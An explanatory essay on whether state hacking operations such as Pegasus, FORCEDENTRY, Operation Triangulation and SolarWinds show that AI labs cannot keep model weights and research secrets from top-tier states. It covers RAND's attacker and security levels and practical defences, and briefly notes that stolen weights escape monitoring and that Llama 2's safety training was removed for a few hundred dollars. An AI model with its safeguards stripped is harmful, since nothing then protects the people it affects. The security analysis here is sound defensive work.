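# Famous state cyber operations as evidence that AI labs cannot resist nation-state attackers

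## The argument and what an AI lab has to protect

For decades, states have broken into foreign computers for espionage and sabotage, and a few of these operations have become famous. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments, can take over a phone without its owner doing anything. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, Russian intelligence put a backdoor in an American company's software updates. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, even though their network had no connection to the internet. Writers on AI safety have cited these cases, along with intrusions into Microsoft and Google and thefts of American military and personnel files, as evidence about AI labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that a top-tier state (one with the most capable hacking services,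 such as the United States, China, Russia or Israel) could copy a lab's most valuable secrets and that no technology company could prevent it.

Most of these writers list some break-ins and go more or less straight to the conclusion. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Top-tier states have broken into organisations that had strong defences and strong reasons to keep intruders out.
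2. AI labs have no better defences than those organisations had.
3. What the labs hold is becoming so valuable that some top-tier state will make stealing it a priority.
4. A state that makes a lab its priority will therefore succeed.

The conclusion has three versions, which writers often conflate. The mildest is that a top-tier state could steal from an AI lab today. A lab could change that by spending enough on security. A stronger version is that no company can resist such a state without government help, whatever it spends, because some of what it would need, such as intelligence-grade vetting of staff, is available only to governments. The strongest is that no defence can work, even with a government's help. The right response depends on which version is true. Labs that are merely insecure today need bigger security budgets, but if no defence can work, the remaining choices are to deter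 the thief, reach an agreement with it, or not build what it would steal.

### Who made the argument, and from which cases

The forecast in step 3 came before the cases. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that states and others would launch increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks on leading AI projects to steal their intellectual property. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk; both authors worked on such risks at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.) They worried that a thief might deploy advanced AI carelessly, and that fear of theft would push honest developers to hurry. Their post, written to recruit security specialists, describes no past break-in. They infer that states will be interested in AI from its value, so their forecast doesn't depend on the famous cases being good comparisons. Muehlhauser also compiled and shared a list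 of high-stakes breaches, which later writers used. One entry describes Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

In May 2022, an essay by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, gave past cases a prominent place in the argument. One section was titled "Reference Class Failures". A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The examples ranged from the sophisticated Pegasus spyware to the hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts in 2020 and the 2022 hack of the chip designer Nvidia by a group called Lapsus$. The Twitter and Nvidia attacks were both probably the work of teenagers who relied heavily on deceiving people. Ladish and Heim thought good security practice could have stopped those two attacks or made them much more expensive.

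A month later the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview with Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that there is no reliable way to stop a really advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. DasSarma thought this was "kind of right" and gave the example of a zero-click attack on iPhones, which works without the victim doing anything. She also thought that Nvidia probably could not have prevented its hack. Wiblin then asked whether anyone should train models whose theft would be disastrous. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing them was a reason not to, but she expected people to build them anyway, and saw her job as noticing and disrupting attacks early enough to contain them for longer. Bloomfield's career guide for 80,000 Hours, published in January 2023, opened with a different state operation, Russia's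 theft of emails from John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, using a fake password warning.

The list of cases grew in 2024. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, by then running Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added Chinese thefts of F-35 fighter designs and of 22 million American personnel records. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It lists more than a dozen operations in a line each, mostly without naming them, from entering an isolated atomic weapons programme to inserting malicious code into software updates. Aschenbrenner credits them to states "or less advanced actors", so the list alone does not establish how many needed a state.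 In August Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed Nevo, the lead author of a study by the American research organisation RAND, who described SolarWinds at length and Stuxnet more briefly. The study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), lists in one sentence organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

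| Writer or speaker | Date | Cases used | Used to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabel and Muehlhauser | 2019 | None in detail | States will attack leading AI projects |
| Ladish and Heim | May 2022 | Pegasus, Twitter, Nvidia | Securing AI takes extraordinary effort |
| DasSarma, in 80,000 Hours | June 2022 | Zero-click iPhone attack, Nvidia | Advanced attackers cannot be stopped reliably |
| Bloomfield | January 2023 | Podesta emails | One slip can have large consequences |
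| Ladish | February 2024 | F-35, personnel files, NSO Group's zero-click attack, Lapsus$ | Labs are not on track to stop top states |
| Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Long list, few names | Only government help will suffice |
| RAND | 2024 | US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, US nuclear plants, Google, Microsoft | Heavy investment does not rule out severe breaches |
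| Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris | August 2024 | SolarWinds in full, Stuxnet in brief | Security against top states is very hard, though not hopeless |

In these writings, the 2022 version of the argument relied on one state-grade tool and on break-ins by young amateurs. The detailed accounts of SolarWinds and Stuxnet came two years later. A company that teenagers could talk their way into did not have strong defences in the sense of step 1, so its failure supports only the weaker claim that companies are often insecure today. Even RAND's entry for Microsoft is based on a theft of source code by Lapsus$, not on any of the state intrusions into that company.

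### What a lab holds

Most of the argument concerns model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Whoever copies the file can run the model without the lab. RAND chose to study weights because so much spending goes into that one object. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model can process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for less than half a cent. A thief therefore avoids almost all of the cost. The thief also escapes the lab's controls, because nobody monitors a stolen copy and further training can remove its safeguards. Ladish reported that his group had removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars.

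Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, and many are short enough to say aloud. Their value is hard to estimate, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years of a lab's unpublished improvements might get something like eight times as much out of the same chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge these secrets much harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered them a more urgent problem than weights because labs were already discovering the methods that future systems would depend on. He also thought labs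 could protect them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

Labs also hold source code and customer data. The code contains many of the algorithmic secrets and takes up far less space than the weights. Customer data includes whatever people and businesses type or upload, which can interest an intelligence service for reasons unrelated to building AI. A state might get one of these assets and miss the others, so breaching a lab doesn't necessarily let it run the lab's best model. Anyone making the argument needs to specify which of these two outcomes they mean.

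The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker could enter a system: machines, software, suppliers, buildings and people. For an AI lab, Ladish includes developers' laptops, email and chat, the clusters that train models, code repositories, the interfaces that serve customers, and the outside software they all depend on. RAND identified 38 ways to go after model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in, and found real-world precedents for the great majority. Strong defenses in one place do not make up for weak ones in another. Nevo illustrated the risk from employees with a calculation for Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 employees can read the weights, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of not stealing them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The chance of a leak is therefore about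 64 percent. The 98 percent is assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows why security specialists want so few people to have access.

### Attackers and security levels

To define "secure" precisely, RAND sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris rough sizes for them. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers criminal syndicates with dozens of members and up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money but start with access. OC4 is the standard work of leading state services, with hundreds of people, up to $10 million, and legal protection at home. OC5 is the rare top-priority operation of the most capable states, with a thousand people or more, perhaps $1 billion, and techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge.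 Most countries can manage OC4 at best, while the strongest can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Nevo said that people who speak of state-sponsored hacking usually mean OC4. Step 4 of the argument concerns OC5, so a famous state break-in is not necessarily an example of the attack a lab would have to survive.

Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably thwart most operations in that category. SL1 and SL2 are largely standard good practice, such as prompt software updates, multifactor login and encrypted storage. SL3 sharply limits who and what can access the weights, and is designed on the assumption that some attackers are already inside. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence. SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights, except for copies in production use, on a completely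 isolated network. RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. It judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, whose upper levels restrict researchers' travel and communication.

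Both writers considered AI labs insecure. Ladish's informed guess in February 2024 was that most were between SL2 and SL3, while Aschenbrenner more harshly compared them to random startups. Both also claimed that no company can hold out on its own. Ladish argued mainly from companies' incentives and limited powers. He guessed that SL5 might take a third of a lab's budget, which would handicap any lab that paid for it while its rivals did not, and he noted that companies may not screen job applicants as a government can. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its first priority, would probably still get the weights of an AGI system despite an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds below 10%. This adds little more than another opinion, because the expert is anonymous and *Situational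 Awareness* gives none of the reasoning behind the estimate.

Hardly anyone defends under their own name the strongest claim, that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed held this view, while others thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence already rules out the most optimistic view, that standard industry practice is enough. He said the most pessimistic view overstates the case, since states are known to have wanted some pieces of information and failed to get them. Ladish called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because it needs money and organisation more than new science. Aschenbrenner also warned against fatalism, because a lab's security only has to stay ahead of the effort that China is actually making at the time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,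 Nevo has since called for a push to the top level, which would make little sense if he thought that no defence could work.

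## Pegasus: taking over a phone without a click

Pegasus comes closer than any other famous case to supporting the claim that no defence can work. NSO Group sells it as a finished product. Ladish said in 2024 that a customer enters the target's phone number and gets everything on the phone. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, wrote that such products let states with no hacking service of their own buy the capability. They noted that researchers had linked Pegasus to the hacking or targeting of a New York Times journalist, human rights defenders in Morocco and Bahrain, and Amnesty International staff, among others.

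In 2016 Pegasus still reached phones through a link in a text message, and a target who ignored the link was safe. NSO then developed attacks that needed no tap. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) lists a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature, which NSO used against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks in 2019, and a 2020 iMessage exploit (code or data that turns a software flaw into access). Apple responded with BlastDoor, which opens incoming message content in a sealed compartment on the iPhone. The next exploit, also called FORCEDENTRY, got around BlastDoor, and Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed it for that purpose.

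### How FORCEDENTRY worked

In March 2021, Marczak and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, found Pegasus on a Saudi activist's phone. When they later re-examined a backup of the phone, they noticed odd files that had arrived just before the infection. They sent these to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. By then NSO's customers had probably been using the exploit for at least seven months. The researchers attributed the exploit to NSO partly because the spyware had incompletely deleted its traces from a phone log, in a way they had seen only with Pegasus.

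Beer and Groß found that the files had names ending in .gif. iMessage automatically processed GIF images outside BlastDoor, before showing the message, so that the animations would loop. But the software that opened each file identified the format from the contents, not the name. Anyone who knew a target's phone number could therefore send files to more than 20 image decoders on the phone, some of them old and obscure. NSO's file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans.

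JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and drawing copies of it wherever it recurs. Apple's decoder added up the number of shapes in a file to work out how much memory to set aside. It kept the total in a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. NSO's file pushed the total past that limit, so the decoder set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it, overwriting other data that included its own record of the page's height. Because the false height was huge, the decoder then accepted commands to draw far outside the page, and these commands could read and change other parts of the program's memory.

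To go further, the attackers had to calculate where things were in that memory. Attackers often do this in a scripting language like JavaScript, which JBIG2 lacks. But JBIG2 does let a file combine shapes bit by bit with logical operations, a feature meant for correcting small differences between a stored letter and the original. Two of these operations, AND and XOR, are enough for any computation. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR with 1 flips a bit, so AND followed by that flip gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from this combination, called a NAND gate. NSO used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer, with circuits for adding and comparing 64-bit numbers, which ran the first steps of the escape into the rest of the phone.

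Beer and Groß ranked FORCEDENTRY among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. They also called a zero-click exploit "a weapon against which there is no defense", short of not using a device. That is fair for the phone's user, who cannot prevent the attack by being careful. But Apple could fix the flaw, and did. A week later it released iOS 15, which moved all GIF decoding inside BlastDoor. An employer can also defend itself by limiting what its employees' phones can reach.

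### How the case entered the argument about AI labs

Pegasus was the most technical of Ladish and Heim's cases, and the zero-click attack that DasSarma cited in the 80,000 Hours interview was FORCEDENTRY. She thought an organisation could in theory have defended itself by keeping anything important out of reach of staff phones, or by not having phones. She considered both very hard for an organisation above a certain size unless it had an exceptionally strong security culture. Both measures limit what an attacker gains from the exploit but do not stop it. She added that the attacks that work most often are social, such as befriending an employee who then lets the attacker into the building.

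In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that advanced states could compromise almost any target, but had to choose their targets because zero-days are expensive. Each use risks discovery, and once the maker fixes the flaw, the attacker has to spend millions of dollars on a new one. This protects most people, but does little for a lab that a state has already made a priority, since a few million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

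DasSarma attributed the attack to a state that she would not name, but a private company built the exploit and sold it to states. To attack a lab this way, a buyer needs money and NSO's consent more than skill. A price in the millions falls within the $10 million that Nevo gave as the upper budget of an OC4 operation. NSO is also one of many firms in the business. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries with a part in the spyware market.

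The tools spread further once sold. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. A customer of a surveillance company was using it in February. By the summer a suspected Russian espionage group had planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The part Google caught in February relied on a flaw Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, so an up-to-date phone was already safe from it.

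Many states outside the top tier can take over an AI lab employee's phone, and so can criminals if the phone is out of date. Pegasus is therefore weaker evidence about OC5 than its technical sophistication suggests. It gives NSO's customers access to a phone, but doesn't include a way into a particular company's servers.

### From an employee's phone to the weights

According to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), someone who controls a phone through Pegasus can do anything its owner can do on it, including reading notes and encrypted messages, and can secretly turn on the microphone and camera. This doesn't give the attacker a lab's model weights, which are stored on servers. Getting from one employee's phone to the weights takes several more steps, and common defences can block each of them.

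| Next step | What the phone contributes | Common defences |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the employee's work accounts | Messages, login codes, the power to approve a login prompt | Physical login keys separate from the phone; no work accounts on phones |
| Get onto a machine inside the lab's network | Passwords, details of internal systems | Connections only from laptops that the lab manages |
| Reach the servers that hold the weights | The names of people with access, and material for impersonating a colleague | Very few people with access; approval by a second person; alerts on unusual access |
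| Copy the weights out | Very little | Egress limits; monitoring of large transfers |

A lab whose staff log in with codes sent to their phones, and can then reach the weights from any computer, has in effect removed the first two obstacles. At a lab with all of these defences, the attacker would also need exploits for laptops and servers, or help from an insider. A top-tier state may well have both, but FORCEDENTRY is not evidence that it does. The later steps also give the lab more chances to notice the attack. DasSarma suggested, for example, that a company whose staff all work in San Francisco should raise an alert when someone opens its files from Omaha. But if hacking one employee's phone doesn't get the attacker in, they can try hundreds of others.

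Algorithmic secrets are much more exposed. Researchers discuss unpublished methods in meetings and chat messages, and an infected phone can capture both without any of the steps in the table. Aschenbrenner argued that an employee could give away a key idea in an hour's conversation. If so, an attacker could learn one by listening through a phone's microphone for an hour. Pegasus is therefore decent evidence that a moderately capable state could learn a lab's methods, but not that it could copy the lab's models.

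### Operation Triangulation

The activists and journalists in the best-known Pegasus cases had no corporate security team protecting them. A closer parallel to a lab is Kaspersky, a Moscow-based security company with extensive expertise in this kind of attack. In *A matter of triangulation* (2023), Kaspersky announced that spyware had infected several dozen iPhones belonging to its middle and top managers. The spyware arrived in invisible iMessages that needed no tap, and sent microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps and location data to remote servers.

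Operation Triangulation was at least as impressive as FORCEDENTRY. It used four zero-days. *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the campaign had begun by 2019 and exploited an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* calls it the most sophisticated attack the company's experts had ever seen. Kaspersky did not name an attacker. Fortune (2023) reported that Russia made an accusation against American intelligence at the same time, and Russian authorities indicated that the two were connected.

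Kaspersky detected the spyware because the phones used the office Wi-Fi. According to its account of the investigation, its monitoring system flagged strange traffic in early 2023 from a network reserved for mobile devices. The staff assumed that the attackers were listening through the phones and reading their messages, so they met in person with the phones in airplane mode, sometimes inside bags that block radio signals. The spyware ran only in memory and deleted the message that had delivered it. After failing to intercept a new message on a spare Mac, the investigators tampered with an attachment on its way to a phone, so that the download failed and the phone kept the decryption key instead of erasing it. After several months they had recovered the spyware and all four zero-days, which they reported to Apple.

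Kaspersky's specialists could not keep a capable attacker off its managers' phones, and Fortune noted that the hack had gone undetected for years. This is a serious result for a lab, particularly for secrets that people say aloud. Kaspersky also said that its business processes and user data were unaffected. It said this at the start of the investigation and had every reason to reassure customers, but its later technical account does not describe the attackers moving from the phones to company servers. Kaspersky was also confident that it was not the main target. The case is therefore good evidence about phones, but little evidence about what would have happened if the same attacker had mainly wanted the company's most valuable files.

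The detection also complicates DasSarma's advice to keep phones off the company network. Doing so shrinks the attack surface, but Kaspersky's monitoring system would not have seen the traffic if its managers had used only mobile data. A separate, closely monitored network for phones, like Kaspersky's, is a reasonable compromise.

### Phone defences and spyware since 2021

Apple has since made iPhones harder to attack. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022, turns off features that attackers often exploit, including most types of message attachment. The best sign of its effect is that the Coruna kit stops running when it detects Lockdown Mode. The kit's developers may have known that their exploits would fail, or they may have wanted to avoid cautious users who would investigate. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the kit also stops when the user is browsing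 in private mode, which does little to block an exploit.

In September 2025 Apple added a hardware defence called Memory Integrity Enforcement to its new iPhones. The chip attaches tags to blocks of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag. This should catch many overflows of the kind FORCEDENTRY used. Apple said its researchers had tried to adapt several real exploit chains to the new protection and failed. That is encouraging, but Apple ran the test itself, using attacks that were not originally designed to beat the protection.

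Pegasus infections have continued. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes text messages that two investigative journalists received in February 2025, with links to a site that Amnesty tied to Pegasus. Those attacks required the journalists to tap the link. Citizen Lab later found that a zero-click iMessage exploit had infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement around December 2025 and January 2026. It believes Apple had blocked this exploit by iOS 18.4.1, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* dates to April 2025, so the phone was probably running software at least eight months old. The infection is not evidence against Apple's new memory protection, because the phones that have it shipped with later software. It does suggest that a lab could block some zero-click attacks by refusing to let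 outdated phones connect.

Other victims have held senior positions or worked for large organisations. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that Pegasus infected the phone of the rector of the University of Belgrade in 2026. Investigators found at least 14 people in Serbia that year who had been targeted with advanced spyware. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) describes infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera by spyware from another vendor, Candiru. Citizen Lab traced these infections to targeted advertisements, so locking down messaging apps would not have been enough to prevent them.

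The courts have had limited success against NSO. WhatsApp sued over the 2019 attacks, and in 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton barred NSO from using the app to reach its users and ordered it to pay $4.4 million, down from an original award that Infosecurity Magazine puts at $168 million. *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO in June 2026 of breaking the order with new phishing links. Hamilton rejected the claim in October because she found the evidence insufficient, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Meta's investigator had described 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO testing, but the company withheld how he found them for fear of helping spyware makers avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own suit in 2024 because continuing might have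 exposed security information. A lab that found commercial spyware on its employees' phones could face the same choice between proving its case and keeping its detection methods secret. The lab would probably have no one to sue if a foreign intelligence service had built the spyware itself.

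## SolarWinds: entering through a trusted supplier

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors and manages the devices on an organisation's network. Thousands of organisations ran it on servers inside their networks and routinely installed its updates. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, used those updates as a way into their networks. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, because the attacker reaches a target by first compromising a supplier of its software, hardware or services. The SVR started with a server inside the target's network, whereas a customer of Pegasus starts with an employee's phone.

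### How the operation worked

The attackers were inside SolarWinds' network by January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they spent the next nine months stealing login details and studying the company's email and software development systems. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert their own code into Orion.

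They did it by tampering with the build system, which assembles programmers' source code into a finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the attackers' tool. The tool checked every second whether a build of Orion was under way. If so, it replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original when the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and prompted the developers to investigate. Anyone at SolarWinds who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

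SolarWinds then signed the altered version of Orion. A software company signs its updates with a signing key, a secret number, so that customers can confirm where an update came from and that nobody has changed it since. The attackers had changed Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so they didn't need to steal the key. SolarWinds released the infected versions between March and June 2020.

The backdoor did nothing for its first 12 to 14 days on a customer's server. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), it next checked for security tools, disabled some, and stayed idle while others were running. It then looked up an internet address that contained the customer's network name in coded form, which told the attackers whose network they had reached. Their reply either shut the backdoor down for good or connected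 it to a server that sent it commands.

At the organisations they selected, the attackers worked manually, collecting passwords and logging in as if they were staff. They routinely deleted the backdoor once they no longer needed it. The US government's cybersecurity agency told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that they also abused the systems that verify users' identities, which let them copy email and other data from Microsoft's cloud (CISA, 2021). The attackers mostly connected from rented servers in the victim's country. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said this had made the attack harder for the US government to observe, because its intelligence agencies have almost no view of private American networks (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021).

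FireEye, a leading American security company, uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. The attackers had been there for several months, but not continuously. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying that they might work for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. The first clue was that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. SolarWinds had missed earlier chances to discover the attack. SC Media reported that two customers had sent support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared to concern it. CISA knew of no system in government or industry for spotting unusual network behaviour that would have caught the attack.

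Nobody has established how the attackers first entered SolarWinds. The company named three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing, or deceiving an employee. It also ruled out a known, unpatched flaw. Nevo later gave Rodriguez and Harris a different account, which he called the best current estimate. He thought the attackers had entered through a company that resells Microsoft products, then used a Microsoft flaw called Zerologon to collect every username and password on the network. Microsoft fixed Zerologon in August 2020, 19 months after the attackers arrived, so the flaw could have helped them only if they had found it long before anyone else. Nevo's account is possible, but there is little to support it.

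He also said that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to the victims, roughly the time from the test run to the discovery. Customers who received the backdoor in an Orion update had it for nine months at most, while intruders were inside SolarWinds itself for nearly two years.

### How many organisations were breached

About 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update, and news reports have often given this as the number of victims. Some of them never installed it, and others ran Orion on a server with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of the rest, and published counts of that fraction differ. SecurityWeek reported early on that a few hundred customers had received further malware, and Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021)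 mentions initial reports of more than 250 breached organisations.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds | Customers that downloaded an infected version |
| More than 250 | Early reports, cited by Vumetric | Organisations believed breached |
| More than 200 | Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris, August 2024 | Organisations where the attackers installed further malware |
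| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House, February 2021 | Compromises known at the time |
| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, May 2021 | Customers hacked through the Orion backdoor |

Nevo's figure is close to the early estimates, but later counts were about half as high. The counts still differ partly because they cover different victims. Neuberger counted federal agencies and companies, whereas Nevo's list includes NATO and the European Parliament. SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through its own product, although the attackers also had other ways in, according to a CISA alert. SolarWinds also worked from a sample of the backdoor's address lookups and had an interest in reporting a low number. Neuberger warned that investigators might find more victims. Depending on the count, the attackers went further at about 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the organisations that downloaded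 the update.

### What the attackers took

CISA thought the attackers mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications, along with openings for further supply chain attacks. The public doesn't know most of what the attackers copied from government agencies. Nevo noted that governments often classify such details and that companies tend to play down their losses.

The intruders stole the tools FireEye used to imitate real attackers when testing its customers' defences. In a statement quoted by HSToday, Mandia said that none of the tools contained a zero-day and that FireEye was publishing more than 300 countermeasures against them. He said the intruders had mainly looked for information about certain government customers. FireEye had found no evidence that they had copied data from the main systems where it kept customer information, though its investigation was still at an early stage.

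The attackers searched Microsoft's source code. According to the company's final report on the incident (Microsoft, 2021), they viewed only a few files in nearly all of the repositories they entered. They also downloaded some of the code for Azure, its cloud service; Exchange, its email server; and Intune, which manages employees' devices. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys. Microsoft forbids its developers to store these in code, and it found no working ones when it checked. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or the systems that run its services.

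The attackers probably took source code from SolarWinds too. The company found that they had gathered files and moved them to a machine they could send data out from, but it could not determine exactly what the files contained.

### Were the victims well defended?

The argument about AI labs starts from organisations that had strong defences, and SolarWinds may not have had them. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors by advertising good security while knowing of poor password practices and overly broad access to internal systems. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack, but allowed the claim about a security statement on its website to proceed. The SEC dropped what remained in November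 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent. After the attack, SolarWinds listed stricter enforcement of multifactor login and of limits on staff access among its improvements, which suggests it had been lax about both.

The breaches of FireEye and Microsoft support the argument much better than the breach of SolarWinds itself. FireEye's business was catching intruders like these, and they still moved around its network for months. Microsoft has one of the largest security teams in the world, but the intruders still obtained source code from it.

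The SVR's effort is harder to estimate. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in February 2021 that his company's engineers thought at least a thousand skilled people had worked on the attack. That would match Nevo's description of an OC5 operation, the rare top-priority kind. But the figure was a guess, and Microsoft had just been breached, which gave it a reason to make the attackers look formidable. Even if Smith was right, the SVR spread those people over a hundred or more victims, so a lab that was a state's first priority could face a larger team than any one of these organisations did.

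### Nevo's two lessons

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that an organisation should hold every supplier with access to its systems to its own security standards. This is sensible but difficult, because customers can rarely inspect how a supplier builds its software. SolarWinds now builds Orion in three separate environments with different login details and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed. A lab could demand something similar from its most important suppliers, though it has little power over volunteers who give their software away.

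His second lesson was defence in depth, which means stacking several defences so that an attacker who beats one still faces the next. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of beating each of four layers, and the layers fail independently, the chance of beating all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. SolarWinds shows how layers can fail together. The Orion backdoor ran inside software that customers trusted to manage their networks, and it could switch off some of their security tools. If a single compromised program disables three of the four layers, the attacker's chance rises to 30 percent. This makes RAND's requirement of *independent* layers at SL4 and SL5 harder to meet than it sounds. A lab would need to check that no single supplier's software can control several layers at once.

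Rodriguez had concluded from the case that such systems will always be imperfect. Nevo agreed, but warned against being "overly fatalistic". He thought any particular attack is preventable and the difficulty is the size of the attack surface. More spending on security raises the cost of an attack, which reduces both the number of groups that could carry it out and their chance of success. He also pointed out that an attacker who takes some of the Pentagon's documents has not necessarily taken all of them.

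### Which defences stopped the attackers

The best published evidence concerns a simple measure, a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections from Orion. The backdoor was useless unless it could contact the attackers, and SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to connect to unknown servers on the internet. CISA agreed that such a firewall would have neutralised the malware. It had seen victims whose firewalls blocked these connections, and none of them suffered further intrusion. SC Media reported that some security experts doubted firewall rules alone would have protected organisations, partly because large networks need so many of them. CISA also cautioned that the measure doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and that some agencies could not operate with it.

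Microsoft said its layered defences kept the attackers out of its most powerful accounts and stopped them from forging logins to its corporate network. The attackers kept trying to get back in until early January 2021, weeks after Microsoft had detected them, but failed. This is the company's own account, and later intruders had more success against Microsoft. Still, a top-tier state got inside one of its most attractive targets and gained much less than it could have.

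We can learn very little about defence from the thousands of customers that the attackers left alone. The attackers shut down the backdoor at organisations that did not interest them, and nobody knows how those organisations would have coped with a serious attempt. Even the customers with strict firewalls may have escaped partly because the attackers had plenty of easier targets. The attackers would have less reason to give up on an AI lab that they particularly wanted to steal from.

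### Could the same attack work on an AI lab?

The supplier route applies well to AI labs, which depend on thousands of outside software packages, on the drivers and built-in software of their chips, and often on rented cloud computers. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. He said that hardly anyone audits the built-in software of GPUs, the chips that train models, and that training tools have enormous chains of dependencies. The documentation for some of them warns against using them where security matters. In 2025 and 2026, attackers compromised packages that AI developers use.

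At SL5, RAND recommends that a lab use only software it has written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. That would close off much of this route, but engineers would have to rewrite or replace a great deal of free software, and the replacements would have far fewer users to find flaws. An attacker might then find it easier to look for mistakes in this little-tested code than to corrupt a supplier.

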